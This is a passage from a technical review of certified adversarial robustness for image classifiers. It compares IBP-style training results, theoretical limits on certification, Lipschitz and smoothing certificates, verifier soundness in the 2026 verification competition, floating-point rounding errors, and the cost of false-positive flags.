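| | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
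| | IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| | SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
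| | IBP | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |

Kaulen and colleagues count a difference as significant only if it exceeds half a percentage point, because retraining with a different random seed can change the results by about that much. Tuning the settings on the test images inflated both sets of results.

The older methods had been under-tuned, partly because later work had dropped the gradual shift from the clean loss to the verified loss. Kaulen and colleagues restored this shift, and it was among the most important settings for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, better settings raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy by almost 9 points and its certified accuracy by almost 4, halving its certified-accuracy gap to MTL-IBP.

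SABR's improvement over CTBench's result is even larger on Tiny ImageNet, but that result is a weak baseline. In its literature comparison, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* lists an earlier SABR model with 38.68% clean and 25.85% certified accuracy. The gains over that model are 3.4 and 1.6 points.

Tuning can matter more than a new method. On Tiny ImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP model's certified accuracy is about 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's published 28.19%, with almost the same clean accuracy as AD-CERT's 40.06%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT is slightly ahead, with 65.08% certified accuracy, although one of the 2026 competition's networks reached 66.04%.

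At a perturbation radius of 8/255, certified accuracy has barely risen since 2021, and newer methods have mostly improved clean accuracy. An IBP model from 2021 had a certified accuracy of 34.97%, and AD-CERT reached 35.84% in 2026. All four methods, including plain IBP, contribute to the combined Pareto front at this radius. Over six training runs, CC-Dist averaged 35.05% and the same method without a teacher averaged 34.89%, a difference well within the margin of error.

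### How much accuracy is lost

The best ordinary classifiers had passed 95% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by 2021, according to Mirman and colleagues. The certifiably trained models in the table above reach about 80% at a radius of 2/255 and between 51% and 56% at 8/255. Even at the smaller radius, their error rate is about four times that of the best ordinary classifiers.

Part of this loss comes from training for robustness, and part from making that robustness provable. The adversarially trained networks described earlier have clean accuracies of 88% at 2/255 and 78% at 8/255. The certifiably trained networks have the same design but reach only 82% and 55%, so these further drops are a fair estimate of the accuracy lost to verifiability with current methods. The drop from 95% is harder to interpret, because the best ordinary classifiers are not limited to this small seven-layer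 design.

The loss in accuracy also depends on the task. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, AD-CERT has 98.85% clean accuracy and 93.98% certified accuracy, while its teacher has 99.43% clean accuracy. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and a radius of 1/255, CC-Dist averages 28.62% clean accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy. An adversarially trained network of the same design has 40.30% clean accuracy.

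Researchers have offered several explanations for the gap, which differ in how much a better method could still recover.

### Limits of interval analysis

Mirman and colleagues proved that interval analysis cannot fully certify some very simple classifiers. Their example has three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle point in one class and the outer points in the other. The sign of the network's single output gives the class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around all three at every radius below 1. But for every ReLU network, whatever its depth or shape, interval analysis fails to prove this robustness at some radius below 1.

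The proof assumes that such a network exists. Its output must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so the output is 0 at −1 and at 1. Mirman and colleagues show that when a network gives the same output at two different inputs, the range that interval analysis computes for some interval strictly between them also includes that output. The computed range for some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore includes 0, so interval analysis fails to prove robustness at some radius below 1.

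The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds, because it only rules out certifying *every* radius below 1. The following network comes close:

$$f(x) = 1 - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9) - 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 0.9)$$

Interval bounds certify the outer points at every radius below 1 and the middle point at every radius below 0.95. Changing the 10s to 100s and the 0.9s to 0.99s raises the middle point's limit to 0.995. A benchmark with one fixed radius, such as 8/255, does not require certificates up to the halfway point between classes.

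A second theorem covers smaller radii, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The points are again 2 apart on a line, with alternating classes, and the output must be exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For a radius α between 0 and 1 (not the training weight α), interval analysis cannot certify such a network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is 9 points at a radius of 0.5 and 25 at 0.1.

The image classifiers discussed here have seven layers, so this theorem doesn't apply to them. Mirman and colleagues also cite proofs that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate the same kinds of function as ordinary networks, with only two hidden layers. These proofs don't guarantee that training will find such networks. Interval analysis matters mainly during training anyway, because branch and bound produces many of the final certificates.

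The better evidence for a limit on interval training is experimental. SortNet, which has a different design and kind of certificate, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its certified accuracy is about 4.5 points higher than AD-CERT's, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher. The stall at 8/255 therefore affects ReLU networks trained with intervals and is not a general limit on certified accuracy.

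### Overlapping classes

Some classification errors are unavoidable because the same input can belong to more than one class. A blurry photograph might show a cat or the back of a dog. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,1 - \max_k\, p(k \mid x)\,\bigr]$$

where *p*(*k* | *x*) is the probability that input *x* belongs to class *k*.

Requiring robustness can lower the best achievable accuracy further. Suppose one class is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and another, equally common, from 1 to 2. A classifier that switches at 1 makes no errors, but at a radius of 0.1 it is not robust for inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, which make up 10% of the total. No classifier can be both correct and robust on more than 90% of inputs, however good the verifier is. If the second class started at 1.2 instead, the limit would be 100%.

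Zhang and Sun estimate this kind of limit for real datasets in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024). They blur each class's distribution by averaging over all inputs within the radius, which makes the classes overlap more and raises the Bayes error. For CIFAR-10, they calculate that certified accuracy cannot exceed 67.49%. The radius appears to be 2/255, because they give the best result of 2023 as 62.84%, which matches SABR's published result at that radius.

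This limit does not depend on the type of classifier or verifier, so it would apply to every model in this section. Calculating it requires the class distributions, which researchers have to estimate from a limited number of images. No model here exceeds the limit, but the competition network, at 66.04%, comes within 1.5 points of it.

There are reasons to doubt that the true limit is so low. Ordinary classifiers get more than 95% of CIFAR-10 right, so the classes overlap very little before blurring. For the limit to hold, about a third of the images would have to be so close to another class that changes of two brightness steps make robust classification impossible, yet people can still recognise images after changes that small. Adversarially trained networks withstand strong attacks on about 73% of the images. This doesn't refute the limit, because attacks can miss harmful changes, but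 for the limit to hold they would have to miss them on more than 5% of the test set. A certified accuracy above 68% or 69% would be strong evidence against the estimate, since chance variation in a test set of 10,000 images is only about half a point.

Overlapping classes also cannot explain why verifiers certify adversarially trained networks on so few inputs. On the same data, these networks have higher accuracy than certifiably trained networks, both on clean inputs and under attack.

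### Conflict between accuracy and robustness

Sometimes the most accurate classifier is not the most robust one. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and all belong to class A, except for a narrow strip of class B from 5 to 5.1. A classifier that recognises the strip gets every input right, but at a radius of 0.1 it isn't robust in the strip or within 0.1 of it, so it is robust on 97% of inputs. A classifier that always answers A gets 99% of inputs right and is robust on all of those, so it gives up 1 point of clean accuracy and gains 2 points of robust accuracy.

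Something similar may happen with images. In Melis and colleagues' experiments, networks of one design had a clean accuracy of 88.67% when adversarially trained at a radius of 2/255 and 78.95% at 8/255, with no certificates involved. A larger radius lowers accuracy under adversarial training, though this doesn't prove that the same loss is unavoidable with every training method.

Certified training can still improve both accuracy and robustness. Over six training runs at 2/255, training models to imitate a teacher raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. Kaulen and colleagues improved both for several methods only by choosing better settings. Their Pareto fronts show the best models found so far, and neither the fronts nor the theorems above establish how much higher accuracy could go.

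At a radius of 8/255, making robustness provable lowers clean accuracy more than adversarial training does, even if adversarial training accounts for the whole drop from 95% to 78%. Most of the accuracy gap at this radius therefore seems to come from current methods for training verifiable networks.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another approach is to limit how quickly a network's output can change. A function has a Lipschitz constant *K* if changing the input by some distance changes the output by at most *K* times that distance. If the right class leads another class by a margin of *m*, and that margin has a Lipschitz constant of *K*, no change smaller than *m*/*K* can close the gap. The certified radius is the smallest such value over all the wrong classes:

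$$r(x) = \min_{i \ne y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_i(x)}{K_i}$$

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents a general version of this result for different norms. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that once the constants are known, a certificate requires only one run of the network.

This method can also produce false positives, because the usual estimate of *K* multiplies the constants of the individual layers. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 2 in the ℓ2 norm, so the estimate is 4, and the certified radius is a quarter of what the true constant would give.

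Designers avoid this by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect inputs without stretching them. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to require a lot of computation, and most such networks had no more than 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses updates that keep the matrices almost exactly orthogonal, and corrects the remaining error after each pass through the data.

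They also replace convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with shifts. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges and a step of one pixel, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image, reversing its signs if the weight is −1.

These changes allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 was up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks, and it kept improving as the networks grew. Scale is therefore less of an obstacle for Lipschitz certificates than for branch and bound.

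SortNet also has a bounded Lipschitz constant, but for the ℓ∞ norm, so its results are directly comparable with those of the IBP family. Its advantage at 8/255 disappears at smaller radii. SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about 8 points below AD-CERT's, and 18.18% on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, 10 points below AD-CERT's.

### Randomised smoothing

In randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies mentioned earlier, the noise on each pixel value usually follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning class has a probability of at least *p* > 1/2 under this noise, the vote's outcome cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

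$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The method uses only the classifier's answers, so it works with networks of any size or design. But *p* has to be estimated from samples, which makes the certificate probabilistic and introduces false positives. Even if all 100 noisy copies of an input get the same answer, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that *p* is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 1.50σ. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, the radius grows to 2.46σ. An input that is robust at 2σ would therefore be a false positive with 100 copies, but could be certified with 1,000.

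More noise allows larger certificates but makes the images harder to classify. Training the underlying classifier on noisy images reduces the loss of accuracy but usually doesn't eliminate it.

*Position* (2025), a paper on certificates and security, contrasts smoothing, which gives the same radius in every direction, with interval and linear methods, which track how every permitted change could affect the outputs. Those effects can differ by direction.

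### Why the results cannot all be ranked together

Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, because any image certified at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255, but an image robust at 2/255 may not be robust at 8/255. A model with 36% certified accuracy at 8/255 is therefore not necessarily worse than one with 65% at 2/255. Comparing them requires verifying both at the same radius.

Different norms cause a more serious problem, because a certificate for one norm can cover changes that a certificate for another does not. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each runs from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets them all change by up to 8/255 at once, which can move the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, well outside an ℓ2 radius of 1. But that ℓ2 radius lets a single value change from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

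An ℓ2 certificate of radius *r* on an image with *n* values also guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes, but only up to a radius of *r*/√*n*. For *r* = 1, this radius is about 4.6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.66/255 on a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet. The network may be robust to much larger ℓ∞ changes, but the ℓ2 certificate doesn't prove it.

LipNeXt's results on ImageNet therefore cannot be ranked against CC-Dist's 14.12% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, which was also measured on smaller images. SortNet and AD-CERT can be compared directly on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because their results use the same test images, norm and radius, and both certificates are deterministic.

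## Checking that certificates are correct

False-positive figures are meaningful only if the certificates are correct. Suppose a broken verifier gave the same answers as α,β-CROWN on the wide CIFAR-10 model at 2/255, but also certified the 1,433 undecided images without analysing them. The usual formulas would give it a false-positive rate of zero and an alarm precision of 100%. Its certified accuracy would rise from 60.28% to 74.61%, but would no longer be a lower bound on the share of robust images.

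In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every property of a set of vision transformers, and no tool found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results were unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

Software bugs like this can produce wrong certificates, and so can rounding. Even a correct proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the network when it runs with rounded numbers.

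### Penalties in the 2026 competition

The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. A tool that guesses gains points on average only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right.

The table shows the results that Ladner and colleagues report for the regular track. The last column combines incorrect results with missing counterexamples.

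| Tool | Correct answers | Incorrect, or counterexample missing |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

A tool also loses 150 points if it correctly reports a violation but supplies no valid counterexample, so these penalties can't be read as a count of wrong certificates. This rule probably explains many of Agate's penalties. On one aerospace benchmark with 45 true properties and 17 false ones, Agate received 17 penalties and no credit for any proof. If it had been issuing proofs carelessly, some would probably have been for true properties and earned credit.

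NeuralSAT's 94 penalties are harder to interpret. It received 86 of them on the sentence classifiers, where it also found 89 fewer valid counterexamples than the best tools. It may have claimed to prove false properties or reported violations without valid counterexamples. The other eight came from SoundnessBench. Without these penalties, NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth.

The competition can also miss wrong certificates. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT therefore lost no points for its 200 vision-transformer proofs. The designers of the vision-transformer benchmark warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

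Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples. Suppose a property holds for every change up to 0.1 but fails at 0.1000001. The input at 0.1000001 could have counted as a counterexample to a correct proof under the tolerance that earlier competitions allowed. The stricter 2026 rules prevent this.

The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime on a CPU, which makes the verdicts reproducible. But ONNX Runtime also rounds, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on a borderline input could depend on such details.

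### Tests with known answers

Problems with known answers give a more direct test of soundness. To create SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks to misclassify particular inputs within the radius while resisting attacks elsewhere. They removed the cases where a stronger attack found a counterexample, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. These had to be hidden because many verifiers run an attack first, and an easy counterexample would end the run before the verifier tried to prove anything. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

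Zhou and colleagues also included ordinary examples, so that developers could not assume that every property was false. In the version in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), however, every property was false. Any claimed proof was therefore probably a bug, but a tool could avoid errors by never claiming a proof.

The 2026 version seems to contain both kinds, since five tools each proved 14 of its 60 properties. α,β-CROWN's team had proposed the benchmark, and the tool's only penalty in the regular track was for one incorrect answer on it.

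SAT ReLU, the set of logic puzzles written as networks, also has known answers. Its designer generated 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, so it can reveal both wrong proofs and wrong claims of a violation. CORA's only penalty and all 14 of SuperSimple's came from this benchmark. Ladner and colleagues say future competitions may use known answers like these to judge the tools directly.

Passing such tests is limited evidence of soundness. If a verifier handled all 206 hidden counterexamples correctly, its error rate on similar problems could still be as high as about 1.4% (at 95% confidence). It could also have a bug in how it handles a type of layer that the test networks don't use.

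### Rounding on deployed hardware

Computers round after most arithmetic operations, so their order can affect the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A single neuron may add up thousands of products, and different processors and software libraries add them in different orders. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the network's answer when two scores are almost equal.

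Some verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but this isn't enough to cover the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the output of the exact network, and practically sound if it also covers every output the network can produce on the deployed hardware.

Theoretical soundness provably does not guarantee practical soundness. If the hardware can add numbers in any order, then for some inputs the range from interval analysis leaves out a possible result. Interval analysis is practically sound if the hardware always uses the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules.

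Szász and colleagues also tested eight verifiers on networks they had manipulated to behave differently in different computing environments. None of the verifiers detected every manipulation. One network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic.

These tests assume that an attacker controls the network and knows a good deal about where it will run. The manipulation that was hardest to detect had no effect in any of the eight environments tested. Measuring accuracy on the deployed system, with the settings used in practice, would expose a drop from 98% to almost zero, but might not expose a manipulation that affected only a few inputs.

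### Whether looseness protects against rounding

A loose verifier has some accidental protection against rounding errors. If its bound is always below the true margin by more than the largest possible rounding error, every input it certifies has a true margin larger than that error.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, give evidence of this effect. They started with 32 MNIST images that Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier had certified, and darkened each one until it was only just robust according to that verifier. CROWN certified 29 of the original images but none of the darkened ones. If the exact verifier was right about the originals, the three that CROWN did not certify were false positives.

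Jia and Rinard tested the exact verifier on 32 borderline images for each of two networks, the MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 network, and ran each network in five different ways. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and way of running the network, they found a harmful change that the verifier had ruled out. They had to adjust the brightness very finely to produce these images, so the result doesn't suggest that a quarter of ordinary certificates are wrong.

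CROWN is not always protected, because its bounds are sometimes exact, as in the two-neuron example at a radius of 1. Jia and Rinard obtained a wrong certificate from CROWN too when they could choose the network's design and weights.

Lipschitz certificates are often much looser, since the usual constant overestimates how quickly the margin can change. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether this looseness is enough to cover rounding errors. The certifier was formally verified and computed with exact fractions, so neither ordinary bugs nor its own rounding should have caused errors. The networks ran in 32-bit arithmetic on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

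| Network weights | Inputs | ℓ2 radius | Wrong certificates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | Chosen by a search | About 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes, on all three networks |
| Normally trained | Ordinary test images | 0.141 to 0.3 | None |
| Modified by an attacker | Ordinary test images | 0.141 to 0.3 | 24, 204 and 370 |

The modified MNIST network looked normal in other respects. Its accuracy was 98.33%, compared with 98.40% before the change, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. The search found that 24 of those certificates (0.25%) were wrong, as were 7.9% of the certificates for the modified CIFAR-10 network, but it could have missed others.

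Looseness therefore seems to be reasonable protection for an honestly trained network on ordinary images, though nobody has proved that it is enough. It does not protect against a supplier who may have tampered with the model. A tighter verifier has fewer false positives but less of this accidental protection.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, does not guarantee that the claim holds. Rounding changes the network's scores, and a slightly smaller radius may barely increase the margin between them.

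### What a safe margin costs

A more reliable fix is to calculate how much rounding could change the scores and require a larger margin. The ordinary Lipschitz check requires the margin to exceed *K*ε, where *K* is the Lipschitz constant. Murray adds two terms:

$$\hat{m}(x) > K\varepsilon + E_{x} + E_{\text{ball}}$$

$\hat{m}(x)$ is the margin that the deployed network computes for the original input. $E_x$ bounds the rounding error in that margin, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds the rounding error at any other input within the radius. Both are necessary because the Lipschitz constant applies only to the exact network, so the proof has to go from the computed margin at *x* to the exact margin at *x*, then to the exact margin at *x′*, and then to the computed margin at *x′*. A separate check rules out numbers too large for the computer to represent.

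This stricter check rejected every certificate that Murray's searches had shown to be wrong. The table shows how the check affects certified accuracy for normally trained networks. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and the EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters.

| Dataset | No rounding margin | Worst-case margin | Margin using measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
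| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to calculate a smaller margin that is still sound.

On CIFAR-10, the worst-case margin removes more than half of the certificates for correctly classified images. Most of the resulting alarms are probably false, since Murray found no wrong certificates for ordinary test images on this network.

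Murray counts an image as robust if the network's answer cannot change, even if that answer is wrong. Attacks changed the answer for at least 33.4% of the CIFAR-10 images, so at most 66.6% are robust. The false-positive rate is therefore at most 31% without a rounding margin, 72% with the worst-case margin and 51% with the measured one.

Rounding error grows with the size of the numbers in the network, while the ordinary Lipschitz margin grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 combines large inputs with a small radius, so rounding takes up much more of the available margin. Network size does not explain the large drop on CIFAR-10, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same design and loses less than 1 point.

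The number format matters even more. The rounding margin eliminates no certificates on any of these networks in 64-bit arithmetic, but the check certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

Linear relaxation can lose far more certified accuracy than Lipschitz certification in 32-bit arithmetic, because its rounding allowances build up through the analysis. When Murray tested GPUPoly, a linear-relaxation verifier, on the same CIFAR-10 network, allowing for rounding reduced its certified accuracy from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though the test underestimated the allowance needed. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, so its published certified accuracies do not account for this loss.

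### Machine-checked proofs

A counterexample is easy to check, since anyone can run the network on it. Most certificates include nothing as easy to check, so users have to trust the verifier's code. A proof-producing verifier also outputs the steps behind each certificate, such as the cases it covered and the bound for each. A separate, much simpler program can then check those steps.

With proofs like these, the checker would reject a wrong certificate, though a bug in the verifier could still cause a false positive or a timeout. The competition could also test ACT's 200 proofs without waiting for another tool to find a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues noted that proof production was tied to a specific verifier and could not test most others.

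Another approach is to verify the certification method itself. Murray did this in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, assuming some standard facts about matrix norms. The certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, which Rocq has not checked. Murray tested its exact-arithmetic part against the formally verified certifier and got identical results on three networks.

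Machine-checked proofs do not reduce the number of false positives, and they cover rounding only if they model it explicitly. The certifier that issued wrong certificates in Murray's tests already had a machine-checked proof, but only for exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard suggest making a deployed network's arithmetic easier to model by using quantised networks, which restrict weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough, the software can round away the differences between implementations, and the verifier can analyse exactly the function that the hardware computes.

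## What false positives cost when a verified model is used

Before release, a developer certifies a set of test inputs to support a claim about the model, such as a certified accuracy of 66% at a radius of 2/255. A false positive lowers that figure. After release, a program can try to certify each new input and use the result to decide whether to act on the model's answer. A false positive then causes a needless refusal or human review.

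### Before release

False positives before release usually do little harm. For the narrower CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 in the 2026 competition, they make the developer understate the model's robustness by at most 6.6 percentage points. No user notices, and the developer can rerun the undecided images with a longer time limit. The understatement matters more if a buyer or regulator sets a threshold. A model that is robust on 70% of inputs would fail a requirement of 68% if the verifier could certify only 66%.

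Some claims cover a whole region of inputs instead of a sample. The properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, for example, cover ranges of flight situations. A false positive leaves the whole claim unproved unless the developer can narrow the region. But a successful proof covers every future input in the region, so nothing needs checking in flight. Certifying a test photograph doesn't cover the other photographs that users will submit, so an image classifier needs a check on each new input if its users want a guarantee for individual answers.

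### Certifying the predicted class

Nobody knows the correct class of a new input, so Wong and Kolter certify the class that the network predicts. If the verifier proves that the network assigns every input within ε of *x* the same class as *x*, the detector accepts *x*. Otherwise it flags *x* as a possible attack.

The guarantee holds because distance is the same in both directions. Suppose an attacker takes an input *x*\* that the network classifies correctly and changes it by at most ε into an input *x* that the network gets wrong. Then *x*\* is also within ε of *x*, and the network gives the two inputs different answers. A sound verifier cannot certify *x*, so the detector flags it, even if the attacker knows exactly how the network and the detector work.

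An accepted answer can still be wrong, because the network may misclassify the original input and everything around it in the same way. The guarantee also covers only changes within the radius ε. An attacker who can change the input by several times ε may be able to push it so far into the wrong class that the detector certifies the wrong answer.

### Two kinds of harmless flag

The detector also flags inputs that nobody has attacked. Wong and Kolter don't report how many, but their error rates give upper and lower limits. Their robust error bound is the share of test inputs without a certificate for the correct class. The detector flags every correctly classified input in that group but may accept misclassified ones whose wrong answer is stable. The flagged share is therefore at most the robust error bound and at least that bound minus the clean error.

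| Dataset and radius | Flagged share of unattacked inputs |
|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4.0% to 5.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 12.8% to 34.5% |
| HAR, 0.05 | 14.1% to 21.9% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 20.3% to 40.7% |

These networks were trained with Wong and Kolter's method. Wong and Kolter observed on MNIST that misclassified inputs tend to be closer to a decision boundary, so the true figures are probably towards the upper end. On the ordinarily trained MNIST network, the detector would flag at least 98.9% of unattacked images.

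Some of the correctly classified inputs that the detector flags are false positives, because they are robust but the verifier cannot prove it. Others are within ε of an input that the model classifies differently, although nobody has tampered with them.

On the robust MNIST network, the detector flags 402 correctly classified images. The exact results from Tjeng and colleagues imply that 144 of these are robust, and so are false positives, while the other 258 are near a boundary. A perfect verifier would remove only the false positives, so it would still flag almost two-thirds of the 402.

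The share of flags that could be false positives differs between the CIFAR-10 models in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues. For the narrower network at 8/255, a detector based on α,β-CROWN would flag 21.7% of the test images even though the network classifies them correctly, and at most 1.3 percentage points of that could be false positives. For the wide network at 2/255, it would flag 25.1% of the images in this way, and up to 14.3 points could be false positives, so a better verifier could remove more than half of these flags.

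### When the check pays for itself

Whether such a detector is worth running depends on how common attacks are and what they cost. Let *p* be the share of inputs that attackers have altered, *s* the share of those attacks that would succeed without the check, and *q* the share of unattacked inputs that the detector flags. Each review costs *c*, and each successful attack causes a loss of *L*. If reviewers recognise every attack, the check pays when

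$$p\,s\,L > (1-p)\,q\,c$$

The left side is the average loss the check prevents per input, and the right side is the average cost of reviewing harmless inputs. The formula leaves out the cost of reviewing attacks, which is negligible when attacks are rare.

If one input in 10,000 is an attack and half of the attacks would succeed, a million inputs include 50 attacks that would succeed. Both rates are illustrative, since the true rates depend on the application.

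| Flagged share *q* | Harmless flags per million inputs | *L* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 20,000 | about 400 × *c* |
| 5.8% (upper limit for MNIST above) | about 58,000 | about 1,200 × *c* |
| One-third | about 333,000 | about 6,700 × *c* |
| 64.5% (upper limit for CIFAR-10 at 8/255) | about 645,000 | about 12,900 × *c* |

If each review costs 50 cents, reviewing flagged inputs is worth the money only if a successful attack would cause a loss of more than $200 when 2% of inputs are flagged, or more than about $3,300 when one-third are. Losses that large are plausible for a bank transfer or a malware infection, but not for a mislabelled holiday photograph.

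The result depends heavily on the attack rate. If one input in 100 is an attack, the required loss at *q* = 1/3 falls from 6,700 to 66 times the cost of a review. Few organisations know their attack rate this precisely, and the rate may change once attackers learn about the check.

A better verifier changes the result much less. For the narrower CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the flagged share is at most 34%, which requires a loss of about 6,800 times *c*. Certifying every undecided image would lower the share to about 27% and the required loss to about 5,500 times *c*.

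Two omissions make the check look better than it is. Attackers who exceed the radius may get past the detector. If half of the otherwise successful attacks get past it, the required loss doubles. An attacker could also submit many inputs close to decision boundaries just to overwhelm the reviewers.

The formula also leaves out a benefit of the detector, because it counts flags on ordinary mistakes as harmless even though reviewers may correct those mistakes. The same CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 16.5% of unaltered images. If the detector flags all of them, nearly half of its flags are on wrong answers, and the reviews are worth their cost even without attackers if an ordinary mistake costs more than about twice as much as a review. But flagging inputs whose two highest scores are close might find many of the same mistakes with almost no extra computation, so the certificate should be credited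 only with its improvement over that method.

### Less time, more flags

Analysis at run time also has to be fast. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds to analyze each one. A typical competition limit is 3.6 minutes per problem, about 6,500 times as long, and the competition's cloud machines are much more powerful than the computers in most cameras or vehicles.

A faster analysis is usually looser, which raises *q*. On De Palma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model at 2/255, leaving out branch and bound lowered certified accuracy from 63% to 51%. If the detector flags every misclassified image, the required loss in the example rises from about 7,400 to 9,700 times *c*.

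Even the faster methods can be too slow for large inputs. Wong and Kolter's analysis needs roughly one pass through the network for every input value, plus more for the unstable neurons. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and they call the computation "completely infeasible" for ImageNet-type images. Lipschitz certificates need only one pass, but the network must be designed for them.

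The time limit depends on the decision. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for ten minutes while a slower verifier examines it, so it can use a cascade and send a person only the cases that are still uncertified. A car approaching a junction cannot wait, and it may have no reviewer to ask. *c* then represents the consequences of braking or handing control to the driver, which can be dangerous.

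### How many false alarms people accept

The best evidence on tolerance for false positives comes from programmers who use tools that search code for errors. In *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) asked Microsoft developers for the largest share of false warnings they would tolerate, and received 375 responses to 2,000 invitations. Of those who responded, 90% would accept a share of 5%, 47% would accept 15%, and 24% would accept 20%. Christakis and Bird advise tool designers to stay below 15–20%, although their figures suggest that more than half of developers would reject a tool at 15%.

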